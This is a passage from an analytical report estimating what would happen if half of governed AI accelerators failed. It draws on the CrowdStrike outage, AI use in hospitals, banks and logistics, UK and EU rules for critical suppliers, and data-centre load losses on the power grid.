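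CrowdStrike dismissed the study as "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they used Falcon or whether their systems had been down. The objection is fair for any single hospital's result. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage in the central United States on 18 July, which may explain some of the failures, but a twentyfold jump in outages on the day of the update is unlikely to be mostly a coincidence.

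The scans could also miss serious trouble. ECU Health's records system stayed up while thousands of the workstations staff used to reach it crashed, so a scan from outside might have found nothing wrong. A server that didn't respond to the scan, though, may have made little difference to staff who had another way to do the same work. Healthcare Brew reports that clinicians at the hospital group Mass General Brigham had to write patients' information on paper.

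Above all, scanning can't show whether patients were harmed, which requires patient records. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) used such records to study an attack on four hospitals. At two neighbouring emergency departments, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, cites another study of nearby hospitals, which found that during the same attack the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 percent.

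Most hospitals recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within a day, so these harms may be a poor guide to its effects. Dennis and colleagues cite an average disruption of over 24 days when a cyberattack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures. That is closer to the thirty-day version of the reference case. Clinicians in the 2023 study said the first two weeks were the worst, before hospitals had developed workarounds.

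### Airlines and banks

United Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights, about 12 percent of its schedule, according to a court filing described in Insurance Business's *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). By Monday 22 July, three days after the update, United and most of its rivals were almost back to normal. Delta still cancelled 1,160 flights that day, almost 30 percent of its operations (Fortune, 2024), and about 7,000 over five days. Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations.

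Delta said that more than half of its computer systems ran on Windows and that staff had to repair each affected system by hand. Its chief executive put the number of servers at 40,000, according to NBC Connecticut. The system that assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights took the longest to recover. *Delta still hasn't totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* (Koenig, 2024) reports that technicians got it running, but it couldn't keep up with the changes the cancellations had caused. Delta's planes were also over 90 percent full on the busiest travel weekend of the summer, so it had few spare seats for stranded passengers.

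Microsoft disputed Delta's explanation. Its lawyer wrote that the crew system ran on technology from other suppliers, such as IBM, and that Delta had repeatedly turned down free help, Computer Weekly reports. Both companies had an interest in blaming someone else, but they agreed that the crew system was the main problem. Such a system can fall behind even if its own servers never crash, because failures elsewhere create the changes it has to process. Southwest had similar trouble in December 2022, when a winter storm overwhelmed its crew scheduling and it cancelled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days.

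In May 2025 a Georgia judge let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike proceed, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The US government closed its investigation of Delta without a penalty, according to Shepardson's *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (2026).

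The effects on banks and payments are much less well documented. Tully and colleagues note that the failure affected large American banks, but they don't say how many payments failed or how long customers waited. The main figure for the sector is an estimate of banks' financial losses.

### The estimated losses of large companies

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the failure caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix found that it disrupted 124 of these 499 companies, about a quarter, although nearly 60 percent of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers. Health companies lost $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion, according to figures reproduced in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could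 Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $44 million per Fortune 500 company, but this must be the average per disrupted company, since the average across all 499 would be about $11 million.

Parametrix monitors the status of about 6,000 technology companies and combines data on past outages with its own model of financial losses, whose equations it does not publish. It also sells outage insurance, so an estimate showing large, mostly uninsured losses is good for its business. But its total leaves out smaller companies, the rest of the world, and knock-on losses to the disrupted companies' customers.

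Delta's and United's own figures make Parametrix's total for airlines plausible. Delta estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million but saved $50 million on fuel, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. That makes a net loss of $500 million. United claimed a loss of $114 million. Together, the two losses equal 71 percent of Parametrix's total. The distribution of losses across companies is more doubtful, because Parametrix counts every airline in the Fortune 500 as disrupted, including Southwest.

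Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the losses, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policies have low limits. It based this range on past studies, not on claims from this event. Fortune (2024) reported broadly similar estimates of the insured loss from the broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the analytics firm CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion). United was unusually well insured. It had to bear the first $50 million, which left 56 percent of its claimed loss to its insurers, and two years later it was still suing one of them for $5 million.

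Scaling these losses by the number of AI chips would be a mistake. The update did not affect Linux, which software companies mostly use on their cloud servers, and Parametrix found that these companies were among the least disrupted. Parametrix also warns insurers against using the event as their main guide to cloud provider failures, because the CrowdStrike failure hit health companies hard, but they are less exposed to cloud outages.

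### Why accelerators could be easier to repair

The reference case would stop about as many devices as the CrowdStrike update did. Epoch AI's figures imply that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million accelerators by the autumn of 2025, so half of those in operation would be perhaps 8 to 10 million. But at eight chips to a server, only 1 to 1.25 million machines would contain them. Five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a repair procedure that worked at one large cloud company could restore a significant share of the world's fleet. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, many of which had to organise their own repairs.

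Data centres also have technicians on site. Many of the machines that crashed in 2024 were in offices, airports and clinics, and CIO Dive quotes an analyst who said many businesses had cut or outsourced their local support staff. However, data centres employ enough technicians to handle routine faults, not to repair every server at once. If a site had 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers and each repair took ten minutes, 50 technicians working without a break would need about 42 hours.

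Most repairs might not need a technician on site. Data-centre servers usually contain a small separate computer that lets engineers restart the machine and reinstall its software remotely, even if the main system won't start. Some of ECU Health's servers load a clean copy of their software at every restart, so rebooting repaired them. Parametrix found that companies with cloud-based systems recovered faster than those that relied on physical computers. But remote repair can still be slow. In June 2025, OpenAI took over 15 hours to fully restore its GPU servers.

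The biggest advantage of an AI chip failure over the CrowdStrike failure is that most ordinary computers would keep working. When ordinary computers crashed in 2024, airlines had trouble checking in passengers and calculating the weight and balance of aircraft. If an airline lost only the AI model that answers customers' questions, its staff could still look up bookings and its planes could still fly. How well other services would keep running depends on how they use AI.

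### Why the consequences could be worse

Over 99 percent of Windows machines were unaffected by the CrowdStrike update, so many customers could switch to another company. Koenig describes a stranded Delta passenger who booked a flight home on Frontier. In the reference case, by contrast, every AI company would be short of capacity.

The timing also helped some CrowdStrike customers. The update reached ECU Health just after midnight, and many of the servers that deliver its health records escaped because they weren't in use. Accelerators are expensive and run day and night, so a faulty rule distributed over 78 minutes might reach nearly all of its targets.

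Owners of governed accelerators might not be able to make the repair themselves. CrowdStrike's customers could delete the bad file without asking anyone, but a correction to a governed chip's rules might need signatures from several stakeholders, perhaps including rival governments. Collecting the signatures could take much longer than the 78 minutes CrowdStrike needed to withdraw its file.

Even after the chips are working again, the backlog could last for weeks, as it did at Delta on a smaller scale. Let *u* again be the share of its capacity that a fleet normally uses and *L* the share of its chips that it loses, this time for a period *t*. If all the delayed work waits, the time needed to catch up is

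*t* × (*u* − (1 − *L*)) / (1 − *u*).

The numerator is the rate at which unfinished work builds up during the failure, and the denominator is the spare capacity afterwards. The table applies the formula to the reference case, where *L* is one half.

| Capacity normally in use | Catch-up after one hour | After three days | After thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 minutes | 18 hours | 7.5 days |
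| 80% | 1.5 hours | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| 90% | 4 hours | 12 days | 120 days |
| 95% | 9 hours | 27 days | 270 days |

These times matter most for training and other work that people still want done later, and much less for chatbots, because many unanswered questions are never asked again. Companies could shorten the longest delays by cancelling less important jobs or adding new chips.

The CrowdStrike update left the hardware intact, so its victims didn't have to replace millions of computers. A governed accelerator that permanently lost its authorisation would be useless even with its hardware intact. Replacing the 7.5 million H100-equivalents in the reference case would take about seven months of the world's chip production at the 2025 rate, even if no other customer received any.

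## Health, finance and logistics services that need AI chips

A mass throttling would directly affect only inference-dependent services, which fail or get worse when they can't run an AI model. Three questions help to predict how badly each of these would suffer:

1. Does the model run on accelerators in a data centre? Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, usually do. Many smaller models run on ordinary processors, or on a chip inside a phone, scanner or vehicle, and would carry on working.
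2. How long can the work wait? A shop needs an answer about a card payment within a second or so, but a mortgage applicant can wait for days.
3. What is the fallback? It could be another AI model, simpler software or a person.

A service is in serious trouble only if it needs AI chips, can't wait and has no good fallback. Adoption figures usually don't show whether any of these conditions is met. They count the organisations that use AI, so a hospital where AI drafts a few letters counts the same as one where doctors use it with every patient.

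### Hospitals and clinics

American doctors have adopted ambient scribes faster than any other AI tool. These scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes for the patient's record. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) found about 60 such products in use in March 2025. They combine speech recognition with a large language model, so most probably need data-centre accelerators.

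The number of products doesn't measure how much doctors depend on scribes. According to the institute, some doctors used a scribe heavily, others used one for only some visits, and some tried one and stopped. Early evidence suggested that scribes reduced burnout and mental effort, but evidence that they saved time or let doctors see more patients was mixed. The task force behind the report included several companies that sell scribes, which makes its caution about time savings more believable. An average clinic might therefore see nearly as many patients without its scribe. But several health systems noticed that scribes most helped clinicians who were always behind with their notes or wrote long ones, so a failure would affect those clinicians most.

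If the AI scribe stopped completely, doctors would write the notes themselves. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in an eight-hour day, and writing a note takes five minutes longer than correcting an AI draft. Both figures are assumptions, and the second may be too high. The doctor would lose about 12 minutes in a one-hour outage, five hours over three working days and about 37 hours over a month with 22 working days.

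An hour without an AI scribe would hardly matter, and a doctor could catch up on three days of extra notes over a weekend. In a thirty-day outage, the doctor would spend more than eight extra hours a week writing notes. In research the institute cites, one doctor in five already spent at least that long on electronic records outside normal hours. A doctor who kept the same hours would need 29 minutes per patient instead of 24, and would see 16 or 17 patients a day. Some patients would then wait longer for a diagnosis, which could harm them.

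Scribe companies are also extending their products to handle referrals, orders and preparation for visits. These tasks matter more than the notes because an unsent referral can delay a patient's treatment, while a late note is mostly a nuisance for the doctor.

Some hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician normally checks each draft, so the fallback is again for the clinician to write the reply. Most messages can wait a few hours, but a few are urgent, such as one that mentions chest pain. If a hospital relied on AI to find the urgent ones, it would need staff to read new messages quickly during a failure. Otherwise an urgent message could sit behind dozens of requests for repeat prescriptions.

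Image triage affects patients' health more directly. This software checks scans as they arrive and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the radiologist's list. If 12 scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read, a new scan waits two hours. Triage could reduce that to a few minutes. Without the software, hospitals could still take and read scans, and a doctor who suspects a bleed could mark the scan as urgent. The delay would therefore mostly affect patients whose doctors had not suspected an emergency. There would be few of these patients in any one hospital, but they could suffer serious harm even in the one-hour case.

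Triage software can run on a hospital's own server or on a chip inside the scanner, rather than in a distant data centre. Running it locally protects the hospital if a cloud company's control software fails, but not necessarily if the fault is in firmware for the make of chip the hospital uses.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised, most of them for medical imaging. The list does not show how many hospitals use each device or which devices depend on remote accelerators, so it is not enough to estimate how many would fail. A heart monitor that runs a small model on its own chip, for example, should keep working in all three versions of the reference case.

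In *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark*, the American patient-safety organisation ECRI warns of a much worse event, "digital darkness", which is a sudden and widespread loss of electronic systems and patient information. Clinicians might be unable to see a patient's medicines, allergies or test results, which could lead to dangerous mistakes. Hospitals might postpone operations or send patients elsewhere.

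Most of these dangers come from missing information. Patient records are stored in databases that run on ordinary processors, so they should remain readable if only accelerators stop. The hospital disruptions after the CrowdStrike update are therefore a poor guide to the clinical harm from a mass throttling. ECRI's warnings about staff are more relevant. Unfamiliar procedures and long hours tire people and make mistakes more likely, and a month of writing every note by hand could have the same effect.

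### What British financial firms use AI for

The evidence on finance is more detailed. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, have surveyed the industry about AI four times. The latest results are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Firms had until the end of July 2026 to respond, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

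DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 percent of the 196 firms that responded to a survey were using AI, up from 75 percent in 2024. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* cites a survey by the software supplier Finastra that puts the share of British financial firms using AI at 99 percent. Finastra sells technology to banks, so it benefits if adoption looks universal. Even an accurate figure would include banks that could stop using AI immediately with little trouble.

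Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56 percent of all the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that foundation models, a category that includes large language models, accounted for only about a sixth of uses in the 2024 survey. The two categories are not identical and different firms responded, but such a large change suggests that a growing share of the industry's AI needs data-centre accelerators.

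Firms also rated the importance, or "materiality", of each system. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that about 7 percent of systems had a high rating, down from 16 percent in 2024, although the number of these systems had risen. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled. By the firms' own assessment, they could manage without most of the new ones.

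Dependence on outside suppliers has also grown. They provided 53 percent of the high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35 percent in 2024. Since there were more such systems in 2026, the number from outside suppliers must have risen by at least half among the firms that responded. Only 24 percent of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 percent for those they build, so some may not know whether a supplier's product needs accelerators.

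AI use is also concentrated in a few firms. Almost half the firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43 percent of the total. A serious weakness at one large bank might therefore not show up in an average across firms.

The table covers five uses of AI in finance. The answers to the three questions are judgments based on how such software usually works, and individual banks may differ.

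| Use | Where it usually runs | How long it can wait | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Often on ordinary processors | About a second for a card payment | Fixed rules, then human review |
| Credit decisions | Mostly on ordinary processors | Minutes to days | An older scoring formula or a loan officer |
| Trading | Ordinary or specialised processors for placing orders, accelerators for some research | A fraction of a second for some orders, hours for research | Conventional trading software or human traders |
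| Customer service | Data-centre accelerators, if it uses a language model | Minutes to hours | Contact-centre staff |
| Coding | Data-centre accelerators | Hours to days | Programmers |

Fraud detection is the most time-sensitive use. If a bank's fraud model stops, the bank must either let payments through unchecked or block them. Blocking them could leave customers unable to buy food or fuel, while letting them through would make theft easier. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed rules, such as stopping any unusually large payment to a new recipient, as long as the bank still has software that can apply them.

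Loan decisions can usually wait, and older scoring formulas need very little computing. A three-day failure might annoy applicants, but a thirty-day failure could make some miss a house purchase if their lender had no other way to decide.

Few firms let AI trade on its own. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT reports that no more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Markets should therefore stay open, though activity may dip slightly, as it has during ChatGPT outages.

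The most widespread loss would be in firms' internal work. Coding and general office work were the most common uses of agents, and operations and IT accounted for about 31 percent of all AI systems, while no other area had more than 11 percent. Most of this work can wait three days. An important exception is a bank whose coding agents stop while it is fixing a security flaw. Shelby cites a May 2026 joint statement by British authorities warning that the most capable AI models can already do more than a skilled human attacker. A bank without AI might struggle to keep up with attackers who still had it, although many attackers would also be short of computing power.

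### A bank's customer service in the three cases

Only 16 percent of firms in the full survey used AI agents for automated messages to customers, but 34 percent either used them or planned to. Firms are therefore still becoming dependent on AI for customer service.

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000 questions an hour. Its AI assistant answers 600, and 100 employees answer the other 400, at four an hour each. The bank's AI supplier, which normally uses 80 percent of its capacity, loses half its chips and has to leave 37.5 percent of requests unanswered. About 225 more questions an hour then go to the employees, who are already fully occupied.

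After one hour, the extra questions would take the whole team 34 minutes to handle. Customers wait longer, but the staff can probably catch up by the end of the day with some overtime. After three days, up to 6,750 extra questions have arrived, which would take the whole team about 17 hours. Many customers will have given up by then, while others will have called several times and made the queue longer. Some will have had urgent problems, such as a stolen card.

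In the thirty-day case, the bank couldn't rely on overtime. It would need 56 more people, an increase of over half, and they would need training and access to its systems. Most of this trouble could be prevented if the supplier could move enough chips from research to serving customers. Otherwise, the bank could reserve the assistant for simple questions and send urgent ones straight to staff, but it would still have to tell thousands of customers to wait.

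### Impact tolerances and Shelby's grid

British regulators already require banks and insurers to plan for failures like this. A firm has to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each (the greatest disruption it considers tolerable). It must then map everything each service depends on and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a "severe but plausible" scenario. Shelby notes that the FCA has made clear that these rules cover AI like any other technology.

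Suppose the invented bank decides that nobody with a stolen card should wait more than two hours for help. The tolerance applies to the service, so the bank would comply even if its AI assistant were down for a month, as long as staff answered those calls in time. The rules therefore encourage firms to check whether customers get help, not just whether a model is running. It is less clear whether a bank should treat the loss of half the world's accelerators as "severe but plausible", since nothing of that size has happened.

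Shelby objects mainly that the usual tolerances measure only how long a service is down. An AI model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, which he calls silent degradation. His example is a credit model that a bank starts using for a new group of customers. It scores every application promptly and the usual monitoring shows no problems, but many of the decisions are wrong. He proposes that firms also set a minimum standard of correctness, test the model regularly on questions with known answers, and switch to the fallback when it falls below that standard.

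A mass throttling could easily make services worse without their operators noticing. An AI supplier short of chips might move its customers to smaller models to save computing. A bank's assistant would still reply within seconds, but it might misunderstand customers or give them wrong advice more often. A monitor that measured only response times would not detect the problem.

To decide which AI systems need the most attention, Shelby sorts them by criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much an important service depends on the system. For substitutability he uses three classes:

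- A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay.
- It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, using people or simpler software, within its impact tolerance.
- It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback.

Critical systems with no fallback belong in Tier 1, which Shelby calls the danger zone. The firm should tell its board about them and try to create a fallback. Tier 2 is for critical systems that can run at a reduced level or be replaced, and the firm should rehearse the switch. Tier 3 is for less critical systems with no fallback, because a firm may later rely on them for something important. Tier 4 is for less critical systems that are easy to replace, which need only routine checks.

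Shelby's first example is an AI customer-service assistant, which he puts in Tier 2 because the firm still has enough contact-centre staff to take over. If the firm cut those staff to save money, the assistant would move towards Tier 1 without any change to the software. His second example is a machine-learning model that checks payments for suspicious activity and has replaced a set of fixed rules. If the firm has scrapped the old rules software, the model is in Tier 1.

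The grid is sensible, but it has a weakness in a mass throttling because Tier 2 treats a second AI supplier and a staffed contact centre as equally good reasons to worry less. In the reference case the second supplier would be short of chips too, so a firm should give much more credit to a fallback that needs no AI chips than to a second supplier.

Shelby also acknowledges that no single firm can see how many others rely on the same supplier. In another example, one AI company provides a bank's customer assistant, office tools and document checks. Each may not be critical alone, but the bank would lose all three at once if that company failed. Shelby has not tested the framework on a real failure, and he deliberately simplified his examples. He suggests replacing the three classes with a score for the time and effort a switch would take, which would make it easier to compare a fallback with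 an outage of one hour or three days.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Individual firms can't fix a weakness they all share, so regulators have started to supervise the suppliers directly. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned about dependence on a few suppliers of AI models and infrastructure. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, reached similar conclusions, according to Shelby. In the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. That figure doesn't measure how much computing those suppliers provide or how important it is, so 79 percent of services wouldn't necessarily fail if those three did.

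The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* explains that regulators can then demand information, assess the supplier's ability to withstand failures and intervene to improve it. They oversee only the services that matter to the whole system, and banks remain responsible for their own arrangements.

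The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the British or European businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

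The first four still belong to companies that own many AI chips, so British regulators can ask how those companies would restore the cloud services that banks use. The regulators have less influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models may run on the same chips.

The European Union has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In November 2025 its financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including cloud, data-centre and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). They started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then considered how important each supplier was to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it, according to JD Supra's *ESAs Publish List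 of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*.

Regulators signalled at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that DORA's direct oversight could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Suppliers already cause a third of the financial industry's ICT failures, according to the first annual report under the act, covered by Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*.

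Oversight can make suppliers prepare and can speed up the exchange of information during a failure, but it can't create spare chips. It might also miss the body that approves updates or issues licences for governed accelerators. If banks relied on these chips, that body would be almost impossible to replace in an emergency. But banks would probably have no contract with it, so it might never appear in the registers that European supervisors use to find critical suppliers.

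### Routing, warehouses and ports

Logistics companies were using software to plan deliveries long before AI accelerators existed. In 1959 George Dantzig and John Ramser published a method for choosing the routes of petrol trucks that supply many filling stations from one depot. Modern routing software handles far more vehicles and restrictions, but its main method is still one that ordinary processors run well. It builds a possible set of routes and then improves it, for instance by moving a stop from one van to another.

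A delivery company's routing software might use an AI model to predict traffic or how long each stop will take. If the model failed, the software could use average times from previous weeks instead. Drivers would have worse routes and some parcels would arrive late, but deliveries could continue.

At ports, too, conventional software decides where to put each container and which crane should move it. AI is often used for narrower tasks, such as reading container numbers from camera images. If the AI model runs on a computer at the gate, a failure in distant data centres may not affect it. If it does stop, a clerk can type in the numbers, but at a busy port a few extra seconds per lorry could soon create a long queue.

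Dispatch involves matching drivers or vehicles to jobs, which is also a standard problem for conventional software. Communication is the part most exposed to a loss of AI chips. Some freight companies use language models to read emailed requests, quote prices and answer drivers' questions. People can do this work, but more slowly, which could leave lorries idle while drivers wait for instructions.

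Warehouse robots often do part of their computing on board. In July 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates its robots' movements, and said it would cut their travel time by 10 percent. If DeepFleet stopped and Amazon could switch back to its previous software, the robots' trips would take about 11 percent longer. That would cause problems in the weeks before Christmas, but far less serious ones than if a warehouse couldn't move goods at all. Switching back would only be possible if Amazon had kept the older software in working order.

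Demand forecasting works well as an example for the three cases because it affects what people find in shops. Suppose a supermarket sells an average of 100 bottles of milk a day, and its forecasts have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 bottles. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the shop needs to stock

1.645 × 20 ≈ 33 bottles

more than the forecast to avoid running out on 95 percent of days.

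The supermarket would probably not notice a one-hour outage, because it orders once a day and can run the forecast later or repeat an earlier order. Suppose that in a longer outage it switches to a simpler method with a typical error of 25 bottles. If it keeps the same 33 spare bottles, it will run out on about 9 percent of days instead of 5 percent. Shoppers wouldn't notice the difference over three days, but over thirty days the shop would run out about three times instead of once or twice. It could prevent the increase by stocking eight more bottles, but it would then throw more milk away.

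Even this may exaggerate the effect, because good forecasts often don't need AI chips. The winning entry in the 2020 M5 competition, in which teams predicted sales at Walmart stores, used decision trees, a method that runs well on ordinary processors. A company with a larger model might also be able to run it on ordinary processors overnight.

These conclusions about logistics are based mainly on how the software works, so they are less certain than those about finance, which rest on survey evidence. A company may have replaced its old optimiser with software that needs accelerators. Small delays can also spread through a physical network in ways that are hard to predict, as Delta found after the CrowdStrike update.

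### Whether people can take over

Companies often name human staff as their fallback. Shelby argues that this counts only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the job without AI and who practise it often enough. He writes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and he calls a fallback fictional if the firm has dismantled the manual process it relies on.

The effect of losing an AI service depends heavily on whether the people who would take over its work are already there. A doctor who loses an ambient scribe is already with the patient and can write the note, though this takes longer. A bank that loses its customer assistant needs more staff, and it probably bought the assistant partly to avoid employing them.

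For the second kind of fallback, a simple formula shows how the burden grows. Let *a* be the share of the work that AI normally does and *f* the share of AI's work that the failure prevents. If people take over all of it, their workload rises by

*a* × *f* / (1 − *a*).

With *f* at 37.5 percent, as in the bank example, the results are as follows.

| Share of work AI normally does | Increase in staff workload |
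|---|---|
| 20% | 9% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 338% |

Staff could probably handle an extra 9 percent of work for a month. At 90 percent, each person would have to do the work of more than four people, and the fallback would fail on the first day unless the company refused most of the work.

Few hospitals are likely to keep extra clinicians in case their software fails. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that nearly 40 percent of American hospitals had negative operating margins in 2023, and it cites a projection that the country will be short of almost 190,000 doctors by 2037. These figures don't show how a particular hospital would manage if it suddenly lost its AI.

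Drills could replace some of this guesswork. ECRI recommends that hospitals practise for long outages and partial failures, not just short outages that end neatly. Losing accelerators would cause an unfamiliar kind of partial failure, in which staff could still open a patient's record but might lose the summary, the draft note and the list of urgent scans. Staff trained only for a complete shutdown might switch to paper unnecessarily and make the disruption worse.

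Real failures are the closest substitute for a large drill, and they suggest that people adapt slowly. In the study of emergency departments near hospitals hit by ransomware, clinicians found the first two weeks the hardest. If staff adapted at the same pace to losing AI chips, a three-day failure would end before they had found good ways to cope, but the second half of a thirty-day failure might be easier than the first. The comparison is imperfect because those departments were receiving extra patients from hospitals that had lost far more than AI.

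British financial firms have reason to check their plans for an AI outage. Only about half of those in the full survey reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems, according to DIGIT, and testing a fallback takes more effort than either. Wraight reports that 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for the systems they bought. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation, but the bank would still need another way to answer customers' calls during an outage.

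The length of a drill also limits what it can test. The invented bank could turn off its assistant for an hour on a busy morning to learn whether calls reach the right staff and whether those staff know what to do. To prepare for a thirty-day failure, it would have to find out how quickly it could hire and train another 56 people while every other bank was trying to do the same.

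## Effects on the electricity grid when data centres stop drawing power

A mass throttling could also harm people who never use AI, if it disrupted the electricity grid. When its chips stop computing, a data centre draws much less power. A sudden fall in demand because large users disconnect or stop working is called electrical load loss. Northern Virginia has had three large load losses since 2024, all caused by data centres reacting to faults on power lines, and none led to a blackout.

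### Why frequency and voltage rise

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use from second to second. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), and the heavy generators in conventional power stations spin in step with it. If demand suddenly falls, steam or gas initially keeps driving the generators as hard as before. The surplus energy speeds them up, which raises the frequency. Controls start to reduce output within seconds, but if the frequency moves too far from 60 Hz, protective equipment disconnects power stations to prevent damage, which can cause a blackout.

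Heavy flows of power lower the voltage along a line, so operators connect devices called capacitors to raise it. If data centres suddenly stop drawing power, the flow drops and the capacitors push the voltage too high. Voltage problems are mostly local, whereas frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid.

The energy stored in the spinning machines, called inertia, slows the change in frequency. Texas RE's *Appendix A*, from the body that monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, explains that inertia determines the rate of change in the first half second. That initial rate is

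*P* × *f* / (2 × *H* × *S*),

where *P* is the lost power, *f* the normal frequency and *S* the total rated power of the generators running. *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that rated power.

Texas is a good example because it runs its own grid, largely separate from its neighbours. The operator, ERCOT, considers 3,200 megawatts (MW) the most demand it can safely lose at once. Texas's inertia changes from hour to hour, so this example assumes 40,000 MW of generators with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, plausible figures for a quiet night. The frequency would start to rise at

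3,200 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 40,000) = 0.6 Hz per second.

With half as many generators spinning, the rate would double. It applies only to the first moments, before power stations and batteries respond.

### Northern Virginia in July 2024

The best-documented loss of data-centre demand began at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor failed on a 230,000-volt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

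Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, as it should, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 66 milliseconds or less, but voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

Data centres protect their computers from such dips with batteries or flywheels, which take over instantly. Many battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also count the dips. They typically switch to backup power after three in a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put the number of data centres involved at about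 70.

Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled after about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal (1.07 per unit), and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors. NERC concluded that neither had reached a dangerous level. It was concerned that operators had not expected the loss, and that grid planning has traditionally focused on losing large power stations rather than large customers.

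### NERC's alert and the larger loss of July 2026

In February 2025 another line fault in Virginia caused about 40 data centres to disconnect from the grid, again removing about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) describes many losses in Texas and the eastern United States since 2022 that planning studies had not predicted. NERC issued recommendations in September 2025, but the responses showed that power companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

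On 4 May 2026 it therefore issued a Level 3 alert, only the third in its history. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven actions:

1. Collect detailed data on how each computing site behaves, including how fast its demand can rise or fall.
2. Study how much demand could vanish at once and whether the grid would stay stable.
3. Repeat the studies when a site grows or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
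4. Test sites before they enter service.
5. Correct weaknesses on the grid's side that make sites lose power after ordinary faults.
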